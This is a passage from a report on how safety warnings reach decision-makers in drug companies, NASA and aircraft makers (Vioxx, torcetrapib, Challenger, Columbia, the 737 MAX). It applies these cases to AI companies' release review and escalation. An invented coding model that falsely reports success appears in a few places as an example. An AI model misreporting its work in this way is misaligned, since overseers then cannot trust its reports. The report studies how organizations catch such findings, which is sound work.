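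*Building capacity for evidence-informed decision making in Canadian public health* (Dobbins, Traynor and Greco, 2015) describes a later project that worked with only three departments and had the broker also advise management on policies and procedures. An AI liaison may need such access to management even more, since her findings can delay a product.

### What still applies at an AI company

None of these studies measured what happens to safety findings at AI companies, so the sizes of their effects don't carry over.

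Some weaker conclusions probably carry over, because they depend on how people learn to work together. A departure can badly damage one working relationship while leaving the organization's total output unchanged. A successor who already knows the work and has the necessary access is likely to take over more quickly than one the company has to find and train. Since trust takes years to build, it also makes sense for the successor to overlap with the person leaving.

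Delays matter more in release review than in most of these studies. The agency whose smoking program stalled for months could restart it, but a company that releases a model during a similar gap has already made its decision. Delays matter less for adopting a method, since a training team that misses one model can usually use the method in the next.

### Backups that fail together

A backup channel helps less when a single cause can disable both it and the main channel. The calculation below illustrates how much less, using assumed probabilities because nobody has measured them at an AI company.

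Suppose a finding passes from a researcher to an adviser, a committee chair, and then an executive. If each of the three handoffs succeeds 80% of the time, the finding reaches the executive about 51% of the time (0.8³). Now suppose a second person can make each handoff if the first fails, also with an 80% chance of success. Each handoff then succeeds 96% of the time, and the finding reaches the executive about 88% of the time.

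If two independent channels each delivered a finding 80% of the time, at least one would deliver it 96% of the time, since they would both fail together only 4% of the time.

Suppose instead that half of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that disables both channels 10% of the time. Each channel also fails for its own reasons about 10% of the time, and these separate failures coincide about 1% of the time. Both channels therefore fail together about 11% of the time, and the finding gets through about 89% of the time.

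Adding a third channel with the same weakness would raise this only to about 90%. Keeping two channels but cutting the shared portion of each channel's failures from half to a tenth would raise it to about 95%. Once a company has one backup, it may gain more by removing a common cause of failure than by adding another channel.

A reorganization is one likely reason for channels to fail together, since it could move the researcher to another division and end the weekly meeting where engineers heard about her results. A shared manager could also delay her written report and discourage her colleagues from raising it informally. Just before a launch, the committee may skim its reports while the engineers stop reading anything unrelated to the launch. Two channels may also depend on the same test, so a bug in it would discredit both.

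In *Prospective Evaluation of Fidelity, Impact and Sustainability of Participatory Workplace Health Teams*, a study of nursing facilities, changes of administrator hurt management support, funding and staff time for the workplace health program. All three depended on the administrator's position, even though they look like separate supports.

The software data also suggest that key people don't leave independently. By Avelino and colleagues' figures, about one in five projects with a single key developer lost that person, and about one in eight projects with several lost all of them. If developers left independently at the single-developer rate, a project with two would lose both only about one time in 25. The comparison is rough, because developers who leave one by one over several years without being replaced would produce the same pattern. In one project with six key developers, five had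 stopped working on it by May 2014 and the sixth stopped in June 2015. The nonprofit that had supported the project had not updated its website since 2014, which may mean the developers all lost the same backing.

A company can look for such causes by asking what would happen to each channel if a particular manager left or a launch were moved two weeks earlier. The two problems may need different remedies. A deputy, which drug-safety rules sometimes require, can fill in if the manager is ill or resigns, but a launch deadline can put the same pressure on the manager and the deputy.

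## Drug companies: trial findings and product decisions

Lawsuits over Merck's painkiller Vioxx made many of the company's internal messages public. Those messages show how one safety finding was handled from the first result, in March 2000, to the drug's withdrawal four and a half years later. Drug companies also have formal channels for such findings, including boards of outside experts who see a trial's results before the company does.

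### Early doubts about Vioxx

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation. Blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach, but it also makes blood less likely to clot. Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocks COX-2 and largely spares COX-1, so Merck expected it to be easier on the stomach. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999.

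Some Merck scientists already worried that Vioxx might promote clots. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) describes a Merck-sponsored study from 1996–97 in which the drug roughly halved the traces of prostacyclin, a substance that counteracts clotting, in healthy volunteers' urine. The academics who wrote up the study toned down their interpretation at Merck's request.

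*How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) quotes February 1997 emails between Merck employees about the design of a future trial. Briggs Morrison warned that barring patients from taking aspirin would lead to more clots and "kill" the drug. Alise Reicin suggested leaving out people at high risk of heart disease, so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident." Merck had a scientific reason to bar aspirin, which harms the stomach and would have made the comparison the company wanted harder to draw.

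### The VIGOR trial

In the VIGOR trial, reported in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (2000), Bombardier, Laine and colleagues randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx (rofecoxib) or to naproxen, an older painkiller, and followed them for a median of nine months. Patients on Vioxx had 2.1 confirmed ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patient-years, against 4.5 on naproxen. But 0.4% of Vioxx patients had heart attacks, against 0.1% on naproxen.

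The paper reported the stomach results as the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but it reported heart attacks the other way round, as a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen. Berman argues that this hid a nearly fivefold difference. The paper also left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), written by editors of the journal that had published the trial, put the full count at 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. A memo that surfaced in the litigation indicated that at least two authors had known about the three omitted heart attacks more than four months before publication. The authors replied that the extra cases did not change their conclusions.

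By the corrected figures, 1,000 people taking Vioxx for a year instead of naproxen would have about 24 fewer stomach events, 8 of them severe, and about 6 more heart attacks. Someone with a history of bleeding ulcers and a healthy heart might accept that trade, but many other patients would not.

### The explanation Merck preferred

Researchers unblinded the results on March 9, 2000, and learned which patients had taken which drug. In an email that day, Edward Scolnick, the president of Merck's research laboratories, wrote that the heart problems "are clearly there" and called them "mechanism based as we worried it was," meaning that they came from the way the drug works.

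A more comfortable possibility was that naproxen, which reduces clotting somewhat, as aspirin does, had protected the patients who took it and Vioxx had done no harm. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its data could not distinguish protection by naproxen from harm by Vioxx. On March 13, Reicin sent Scolnick the only study she could find on whether a painkiller of naproxen's type protects the heart, and it concerned a different drug. Two weeks later, Merck issued a press release giving the naproxen explanation. Green points out in *Direct-to-Consumer Advertising and Pharmaceutical Ethics* that the release did not mention the possibility that Vioxx itself caused clots.

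In trials that researchers reviewed in 2001, aspirin prevented about 30% of heart attacks. If naproxen did the same and Vioxx had no effect, the Vioxx group would have had about 1.4 times as many heart attacks as the naproxen group. It had five times as many, with a 95% range of 1.68 to 20.13, so even if naproxen was as protective as aspirin, that would not easily explain the difference. Without the three missing heart attacks, the range begins at 1.39, which is just low enough for that level of protection to explain the difference.

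Scolnick took the finding to Merck's board on April 25, less than seven weeks after the unblinding. By then he was defending the naproxen explanation. His scientists had partly unblinded another trial, an Alzheimer's study that compared Vioxx with a placebo in more than 2,000 people, and had found no difference in heart problems. The ten directors, three of them physicians, thought the explanation reasonable.

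The finding had reached the top of the company quickly, but the same person brought both the data and the interpretation, and Green's account of the meeting mentions no outside expert who argued the other side. Scolnick himself still had doubts, and in January 2001 he wrote to the chief executive, partly in capital letters, that nobody could prove naproxen accounted for the whole difference. In August 2001, Morrison wrote that the company's analysis seemed "wishful thinking, not a critical interpretation of the data."

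### Four more years on sale

Merck gave the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000. An FDA reviewer noted that no placebo-controlled trial supported the naproxen explanation. In February 2001 a committee of outside advisers recommended that the label mention the heart risk, but did not press for a new trial. According to Berman, seven of the ten invited experts had interests in the products of the companies under review, and the FDA did not disclose most of the details. Six months after the committee's recommendation, one of these experts, the cardiologist Steven Nissen, wrote with two colleagues that a trial of the heart risk was "mandatory."

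The FDA sent Merck a warning letter in September 2001 for promoting the naproxen explanation without telling doctors that it was a hypothesis. The label didn't change until April 2002, 22 months after Merck submitted the results. Merck had resisted the FDA's wording, and the heart data went under "precautions" rather than the more prominent "warnings."

In 2000, Merck discussed a dedicated study of Vioxx's heart safety. According to internal documents that Berman cites, the reasons against it were that there was no "compelling marketing need" and that the study might suggest Merck lacked confidence in the drug. Vioxx was competing with Celebrex, a similar painkiller, and Merck spent $160.8 million that year advertising Vioxx to the public.

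Merck's researchers thought it would be unethical to give people Vioxx or a placebo just to see whether Vioxx harmed them. Green accepts this objection but asks why Merck did not test naproxen against a placebo. Such a trial would have exposed nobody to Vioxx, and it would have tested Merck's own explanation, that naproxen protects the heart. But if the explanation had proved correct, Merck would have paid to show a benefit of a rival's product.

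Pooling the existing trials might have been enough to reveal the heart attack risk of Vioxx before it was withdrawn. In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) calculated that by the end of 2000 the pooled trials showed 2.3 times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on the comparison treatments (95% range 1.22 to 4.33). In observational studies, naproxen lowered the risk by only about 14%. They concluded that Vioxx should have been withdrawn several years earlier. However, they published after the withdrawal, when the answer was known, and VIGOR may have supplied nearly half of the 52 heart attacks in their calculation. A 2001 pooled analysis, with five Merck employees among its seven authors, had found no excess risk. The choice of trials and outcomes can evidently change the result of a pooled analysis, which is a reason to fix both beforehand.

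### The trial that ended Vioxx

Merck ran a trial called APPROVe to see whether Vioxx (rofecoxib) prevented growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx had confirmed heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Allowing for time in the trial, the risk was 1.92 times as high on Vioxx (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11).

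Because the trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, Merck could no longer explain the difference in cardiovascular events as a benefit of naproxen. The trial's monitoring board and steering committee recommended stopping it about two months early. The trial ended on September 30, 2004, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide the same day. The drug was earning about $2.5 billion a year. More than 80 million people had taken it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*.

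### The critics and the Martin report

Merck's directors set up a special committee in November 2004 to examine what senior managers had done. The committee hired John Martin, a former federal judge in private practice. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *In re Vioxx Products Liability Litigation* (2007), Martin and 20 lawyers and assistants investigated for 20 months with access to millions of pages of documents, and Merck was charged about $22 million for the work.

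Martin concluded that senior management had acted appropriately. He thought Merck's scientists had been wrong about naproxen but had sincerely believed their explanation. He was more critical of the sales operation. FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"* mentions a marketing list of "36 Physicians to Neutralize," with notes on how to win them over. Martin did not excuse such practices, but he found no evidence that senior managers had encouraged them.

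Krumholz and colleagues are far more critical. They say Merck suspected the danger early and tried to manage how outside scientists described it. Each side had a stake in the dispute, since Krumholz and colleagues had taken part in the litigation at the plaintiffs' request and Merck had paid for Martin's work. The court also ruled that the main purpose of Martin's investigation was to help with possible lawsuits. It let Merck withhold the interview notes, so outsiders cannot check what the witnesses told him.

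The two accounts differ mostly over motive. Scolnick may have honestly changed his mind when he saw the Alzheimer's data, or he may have accepted them because he wanted Vioxx to be safe, and his emails fit either reading. Green argues that good faith is too low a standard for a company that sells medicines, and that Merck should have based its decisions on reliable data. That seems right, and it makes motive less important. Nobody at Merck had decided in advance how many heart attacks would require another trial, so its managers could sincerely choose whichever explanation let them carry on.

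### How a data monitoring board works

Patients and doctors in a blinded trial do not know who is getting the drug. Most of the company's staff do not know either, because knowing could influence how they run the trial. Somebody still has to watch for harm, so the company appoints a data monitoring board of outside physicians and statisticians.

A statistician who holds the treatment codes gives the board the results for each group. The board discusses them in private and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. It usually sends its recommendation to a steering committee or directly to the company, which makes the formal decision. However, a company that ignored a recommendation to stop would need to give regulators and its patients a strong justification.

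Many boards work with a stopping rule, a threshold for ending the trial that its designers set beforehand. The threshold has to be stricter than usual because the board looks at the data repeatedly. If a drug has no effect, applying the ordinary 5% test once gives a 5% chance of a false alarm, but applying it at five evenly spaced points raises that chance to about 14%. Designers can compensate by requiring stronger evidence at the early looks. They may also require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, since continuing a dangerous trial is worse than ending a harmless one.

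Board members normally treat a trial's stopping rule as a guide and use their judgment as well. APPROVe had no formal stopping rule, and its board still recommended stopping the trial.

VIGOR also had an independent monitoring board. *Brian Deer on Vioxx* reports that it met in November 1999 to discuss "excess deaths and cardiovascular experiences," four months before Merck saw the results. The trial continued. The board faced the same ambiguity about naproxen that Merck later did, and the trial's designers had not planned a separate analysis of heart problems. One of the Alzheimer's trials that reassured Merck had no monitoring board.

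### Torcetrapib

Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, and hoped it would prevent heart attacks. The company tested the drug in a trial called ILLUMINATE. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that 7,533 patients took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and 7,534 took atorvastatin with a placebo. Pfizer planned to follow the patients for an average of four and a half years.

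The trial lasted a median of 550 days. In early December 2006, the monitoring board saw that 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group, according to Patient Care Online. If torcetrapib had no effect on survival, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. The board also saw more cardiovascular events in the torcetrapib group.

The board gave its recommendation to the steering committee, which passed it to Pfizer. Pfizer said in a statement on Saturday, December 2, that it had learned of the recommendation that day and was stopping all torcetrapib trials. It notified the FDA at 4 p.m. The Mail & Guardian reported that, according to the chief executive, Pfizer heard on Friday, which would mean the company still took only about a day to act.

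Pfizer's managers seem to have had no warning. PharmaTimes' *Pfizer faces share price collapse as torcetrapib is terminated* (2006) notes that the company had held an upbeat meeting for analysts two days before the termination, and that an executive had told investors that week that Pfizer was preparing to apply for approval. The managers had not seen the deaths as they accumulated, so they could not have explained them away.

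| Trial | Vioxx or torcetrapib compared with | Harm in the two groups | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR (2000) | Naproxen | 20 heart attacks against 4 | Merck kept selling Vioxx |
| APPROVe (2004) | Placebo | 46 clotting events against 26 | Merck withdrew Vioxx the day the trial ended |
| ILLUMINATE (2006) | Atorvastatin with placebo | 82 deaths against 51 | Pfizer stopped all trials within about a day |

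The two cases don't show that Pfizer behaved better than Merck, because Pfizer's decision was easier. Torcetrapib was not yet on sale, so Pfizer gave up future profits but did not have to tell millions of customers that they had been taking a dangerous drug. Heart disease was also the main subject of the ILLUMINATE trial, so nobody could dismiss a death as a side issue.

Merck's two trials make a fairer comparison, since the company and the drug were the same. Merck explained away a fivefold difference in 2000 but acted at once on a twofold difference in 2004. The second trial compared the drug with a placebo, and its result came with a recommendation from outside the company to stop. It is impossible to tell from one drug which of these mattered more, and by 2004 Merck had also faced four more years of criticism.

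### AstraZeneca's review of its failed projects

Monitoring boards deal with one trial at a time. AstraZeneca tried to change how its managers judged evidence across all their projects. Cook and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline*, reviewed the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 to find out why most had failed. They condensed the results into five requirements, the "5R" framework:

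- **Right target:** there is good evidence that the biological target matters in the disease.
- **Right tissue:** enough of the drug reaches the place where it has to act.
- **Right safety:** the useful dose is well below the harmful one.
- **Right patient:** the team knows which patients are likely to benefit.
- **Right commercial potential:** the drug would offer something that existing treatments don't.

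The company had encouraged teams to advance many candidates. Under the new framework, a team had to produce evidence on these points before its project advanced, and managers tried to reward "truth-seeking," including decisions to end a weak project early. The framework resembles method adoption more than release review because it changed the routine for every project.

*Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (Morgan et al., 2018) compares success rates before and after the company adopted the framework. Between 2005 and 2010, 4% of drug candidates got from nomination to the end of phase III, the last large trials before a company applies for approval. Between 2012 and 2016, the rate was 19%.

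The figures do not prove that the framework caused the improvement. AstraZeneca reorganized its research over the same years, and no comparable group of projects continued under the old rules. Results in the first period were unusually poor, so some recovery was likely anyway. The people who reported the success worked for the company.

A company's success rate can also rise without it producing any more drugs. Suppose a company starts 100 projects and 4 succeed. If it had never started 79 of the failures, it would have had 4 successes from 21 projects, a rate of 19% instead of 4%. That would save money and spare patients from pointless trials, but it would mean the company had become better at ruling out projects that would fail, not necessarily at inventing medicines.

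### The EU's qualified person

Once a drug is on sale, much of the evidence about its safety comes from scattered reports by doctors and patients. Under EU Directive 2001/83/EC, a company that holds a marketing authorization must always have one named person responsible for setting up and maintaining the system that collects and assesses these reports. This person, called the qualified person for pharmacovigilance (the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects), must live and work in the EU.

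Implementing Regulation 520/2012 also requires the company to give the qualified person enough authority to influence how the system performs. Regulators can contact this person at any hour, and the company must document who takes over when this person is absent.

This requirement comes close to a legal remedy for relying on one person to carry findings. But it protects the role better than the judgment of whoever fills it, because management can put the same pressure on the back-up. The qualified person also cannot take a drug off the market alone. An earlier version of the requirement was in force while Vioxx was on sale in Europe, and it did not lead to an early withdrawal.

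Some AI companies name a safety officer in their own rules. Unlike a drug firm, which cannot abolish its qualified person, these companies can remove the role whenever they like by rewriting the rules.

### What worked, and what AI companies lack

Companies acted quickly when comparative results went to people who had no stake in a product's launch. In ILLUMINATE and APPROVe, a statistician sent the data to an outside board without going through the marketing department or an executive who could choose the interpretation. NASA's independent technical authority rests on a similar idea. The trial protocols also specified beforehand which events would count, and in APPROVe a committee that did not know who had taken which drug confirmed each one.

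None of these features was enough by itself. VIGOR had an independent board, blinded reviewers and a detailed protocol, but the protocol was written for stomach problems. When the trial produced a serious result unrelated to the stomach, Merck had no rule to apply.

AI companies will often be in that position, because they have few agreed endpoints. Cardiologists broadly agree on what a heart attack is and that a drug should not cause one. There is no such agreement on how often a coding model may falsely report success, or even on how to count false reports. A model can also change during testing, unlike a drug, which stays the same molecule throughout a trial.

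Drug companies also have to submit their data to a licensing authority and get its permission before they can sell a new medicine. The FDA was slow to act on Vioxx, but its procedures exposed facts that Merck had left out elsewhere. Curfman and his fellow editors first learned of the three missing heart attacks in 2001, when the FDA published updated data. AI developers generally don't have to submit complete alignment results to an agency that can refuse a release, so a similar omission could go unnoticed for much longer.

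An AI company could still copy part of the arrangement without a regulator. In the invented case of the coding model, the company could decide before the final tests to retrain the model if its false success rate exceeds 4%, and send the results to outside reviewers and the product team at the same time. The sales team would then know about the condition before promising a delivery date. The threshold would be partly arbitrary, and the researchers might later find that they had measured the wrong thing, as the designers of VIGOR did.

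## Aerospace firms: engineers' warnings and flight decisions

In the best-known aerospace accidents, warnings stopped below board level, and investigators could often name the last person to receive them. Merck's board, by contrast, heard about the Vioxx heart attacks within seven weeks.

### The Applegate memo

On June 12, 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door near Windsor, Ontario. Pressure in the hold dropped at once, and the air in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down, damaging the control cables that ran through it. The pilots managed to land, and everyone survived.

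Convair, a division of General Dynamics, supplied parts of the DC-10 as a subcontractor to McDonnell Douglas. Two weeks after the Windsor accident, Convair's director of product engineering, Dan Applegate, wrote a memo to J.B. Hurt, who managed the division's DC-10 work. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), Applegate pointed out that a door had also blown off in a ground test in 1970. He called McDonnell Douglas's repairs "Bandaid fixes" and expected airlines to lose planes over the next 20 years unless the design changed. He argued that repairing the door would not be enough, because a bomb or a collision could also open the hold and collapse the floor.

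Hurt did not dispute the facts. He worried that Convair might have to pay for the changes if it raised the subject. Convair's senior managers decided not to approach McDonnell Douglas, which they assumed already knew about the problem. This was an example of what Carlile calls a pragmatic boundary, because everyone at Convair understood the warning but passing it on could have cost the company money.

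On March 3, 1974, the same door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 soon after takeoff from Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died. The memo became public in the lawsuits that followed.

Convair's managers were probably right that McDonnell Douglas knew about the problem. After the Windsor accident, US investigators had recommended changes to the door and the floor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had drafted an airworthiness directive, an order that airlines must obey, but never released it. According to Design News, the head of the FAA instead agreed with the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division that the manufacturer would issue service bulletins, which the FAA did not enforce. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* quotes a description of the arrangement as "a gentleman's agreement."

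One bulletin called for a plate that would stop baggage handlers from forcing the door handle shut. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* reports that three inspectors signed records for work on the Turkish plane's door that nobody had completed.

Sending the memo to McDonnell Douglas might therefore have changed nothing. Sending it to the FAA's regional office, which had begun work on the directive before the head of the agency intervened, would probably have done more good. A supplier's written prediction of crashes would have made an informal agreement much harder to defend.

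### The night before Challenger

NASA's space shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Inspections of used boosters showed erosion of the rings "with some regularity," according to TU Delft's *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The worst leak of hot gas past a ring came in January 1985, on a flight whose O-rings were at 53°F (12°C).

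On July 31, 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering. He warned that NASA could lose a shuttle and its crew unless Thiokol made the joint its top priority. The Online Ethics Center notes that he sent a copy to Allan McDonald, who directed the booster motor project. Thiokol had a task force working on the seals that year, but the shuttles kept flying.

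The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening of January 27, 1986. The forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). In a teleconference, Lund told NASA that Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programs, supported their recommendation.

Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, objected to a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. By his own account, he may have added that NASA might have to wait until April under the rule. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the contractor's recommendation but would not launch against it.

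Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. When Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

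Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he and his colleagues were instead trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. An AI company can make the same switch without noticing if its reviewers start asking a researcher to prove that a model is unsafe instead of asking for evidence that it is safe.

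The engineers also had trouble supporting their warning with numbers. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, but he had no data to do so. Someone else noted that hot gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, which made temperature look irrelevant. But that comparison left out the flights without problems. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later analyzed all 23 earlier flights with usable records. All four flights below 65°F had damaged O-rings in the booster joints, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 250 chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest. This analysis would not have shown what would happen at 26°F, far colder than any previous launch, but it would have given Boisjoly a much better answer when he was asked to quantify his concern.

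McDonald, who was at the launch site in Florida, is well known for refusing to sign the launch recommendation. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, since Kilminster normally signed such documents. Kilminster signed this one too. A refusal to sign can stop a launch only if the rules require that person's signature. McDonald did argue with the NASA managers, telling them he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Earlier, though, he had asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that a second O-ring would seal the joint if the first one leaked, and Hardy took this as support for launching.

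### Where the warning stopped

NASA numbered its levels of shuttle management from IV, the contractors, up to I, headquarters.

| Level | Officials | What they knew before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| IV, Morton Thiokol | Lund and Kilminster | The engineers' objections, before and during the private discussion |
| III, Marshall | Mulloy and Reinartz | Thiokol's first recommendation and its reversal |
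| II, shuttle program | Arnold Aldrich | Neither |
| I, headquarters | Jesse Moore | Neither |

Reinartz testified that he himself decided not to take the matter to Aldrich, although his deputy, Judson Lovingood, had advised him to. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by telephone around midnight about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. He considered them a Level III problem that Thiokol and Marshall had already resolved.

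NASA had other channels for the same information. Mulloy's project was supposed to log flight anomalies for Aldrich's office, but did not count O-ring erosion as one. The project had formally restricted launches because of the seals, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row without Aldrich or Moore knowing. Thiokol and Marshall engineers were testing the joint together, but they did not report to Aldrich's office, and the budget for new test hardware did not go through it either. Most of these channels failed because they depended on the same few people at Marshall, who judged the erosion tolerable.

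Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. People tend to say such things after a disaster, so his testimony is weak evidence. Hardy's statement is stronger evidence because he made it before the launch. If Thiokol had kept to its first recommendation, Marshall would probably have postponed the launch.

### Requests for pictures of Columbia

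On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight* describes how engineers noticed the strike on film the next morning. The film didn't show whether the foam had damaged the wing, so they wanted pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which military telescopes or satellites might have been able to take.

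Three requests went to NASA managers by different routes. The head of the group that had studied the launch film sent one, a manager at the main shuttle contractor sent another, and Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, sent the third. Rocha had already sent an e-mail asking whether anyone had told the crew to inspect the wing, but he got no answer. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* lists that e-mail among eight missed opportunities.

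Two managers approached the Defense Department informally. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, then tried to find out who needed the pictures. The people she asked knew of no formal requirement, and she did not ask Rocha's team. NASA withdrew the request on January 22. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He showed it to colleagues but never sent it to the managers. Columbia broke up as it returned on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

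A single decision ended all three requests, so they did not work as backups for one another. Managers also wanted the engineers to show that the pictures were mandatory, which they could hardly do without knowing how bad the damage was, and they needed the pictures to find that out. An alignment researcher may have the same problem if she needs a week of computing time to find out whether an odd result is serious, but the company approves the time only for results already known to be serious.

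Harold Gehman, who chaired the investigation, told Congress that bureaucracy had kept NASA from accepting another government agency's offer of images. Furniss reported at the time that nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome. The investigators later judged that a rescue by a second shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognized the damage early enough.

### Overruled engineers or accepted risk

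The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging and overruled their engineers, who had recognized the danger, to accommodate a major customer.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The designers had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings. When erosion first appeared, in 1981, engineers studied it, decided that the joint still had a safety margin, and recommended that flights continue. When later damage was somewhat worse, they compared it with damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Engineers and managers both took part, mostly while following the rules. At the teleconference, the engineers were arguing against a judgment they had helped to make, using data that looked weak by NASA's usual standards.

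Much of the testimony fits her account. Boisjoly told the Commission that test results had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal temperatures. The Commission also found that in the reviews before the launch, neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers had considered the erosion critical. *Decision Making at NASA*, by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, describes a similar history with foam. Engineers early in the shuttle program considered foam loss dangerous, but after many shuttles had lost foam and landed safely, managers came to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem.

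The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed both shuttle losses partly on NASA's organizational system. Vaughan worked with the board on that part of its report, so the finding is not independent support for her account.

Her account better explains why NASA was still flying with a known flaw in January 1986 than what happened in the teleconference. The engineers objected that night, and Lund changed his recommendation after pressure from a customer and a superior. The two explanations are compatible if the first covers the years when engineers and managers both accepted the flaw, and the second covers the evening when managers overruled engineers who no longer accepted it.

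The invented coding model shows how gradual acceptance could work at an AI company. The rate of false success messages tripled from 2% to 6% between two models, which anyone would notice. If the rate instead rose by a fifth with each release, and reviewers compared each model only with its predecessor, it would reach about 6% after six releases without any comparison looking alarming.

A second messenger would help most when managers below the top are holding back an objection, because someone who can take it straight to the decision-maker may prevent a disaster. On January 27, a call from Boisjoly or McDonald to Aldrich might have done so. But in early 1985, a second messenger from the same group would probably have told Aldrich that the erosion was acceptable, because most of the group believed it. A company in that situation needs someone who did not take part in the earlier decisions.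 It could also print the original limit in every report, beside the result for the previous model, which would take almost no effort.

### Technical authority and formal dissent

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent technical authority at NASA that would be responsible for the technical requirements, approve every waiver of them, and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or program costs. A manager in Mulloy's position could then no longer waive a launch restriction or decide alone that erosion was routine.

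NASA's first version of technical authority relied on a few designated experts. In 2006 the agency adopted a broader system in which engineers at each NASA center report through a technical chain to the agency's chief engineer, while program managers report through a separate chain. Safety and medical staff have similar chains. The program manager still runs the program, but needs the technical authority's agreement to depart from its requirements.

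At NASA, someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while disagreeing, or file a formal dissent. For a dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions, and their recommendations. The document then goes to the next level of management on each side and can go up to NASA's administrator. Reinartz could not have settled such a dissent by himself. But the procedure depends on somebody being willing to start it, and nobody spoke when he asked whether anyone disagreed.

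Before a shuttle launch in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recommended against flying because foam might still come off the tank. This time the warning reached the administrator, Michael Griffin. He decided to launch anyway, partly because the crew could wait at the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the two officials did not appeal. The flight went safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right. Shuttles had also flown successfully 24 times before an O-ring failure destroyed Challenger.

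This dissent changed little about the launch decision. But the person who made the decision knew what his most senior technical advisers thought and took responsibility for overruling them, which neither Aldrich nor Moore had the chance to do in 1986.

The shuttle's later record is also weak evidence. It flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but at the earlier rate of two shuttles lost in 113 flights, the chance of that was still about 67%. NASA also changed the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so even a much longer safe record wouldn't show how much the technical authority contributed.

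### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

Some Boeing employees were responsible for telling the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about problems. The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes manufacturers' employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. Since 2009, Boeing has selected and managed these employees, and the FAA has overseen the unit they belong to.

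Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered a flight-control system called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the most detailed public account of how the plane got approval.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers and let it move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time and activate again after the pilots had countered it. The low-speed version needed a signal from only one sensor.

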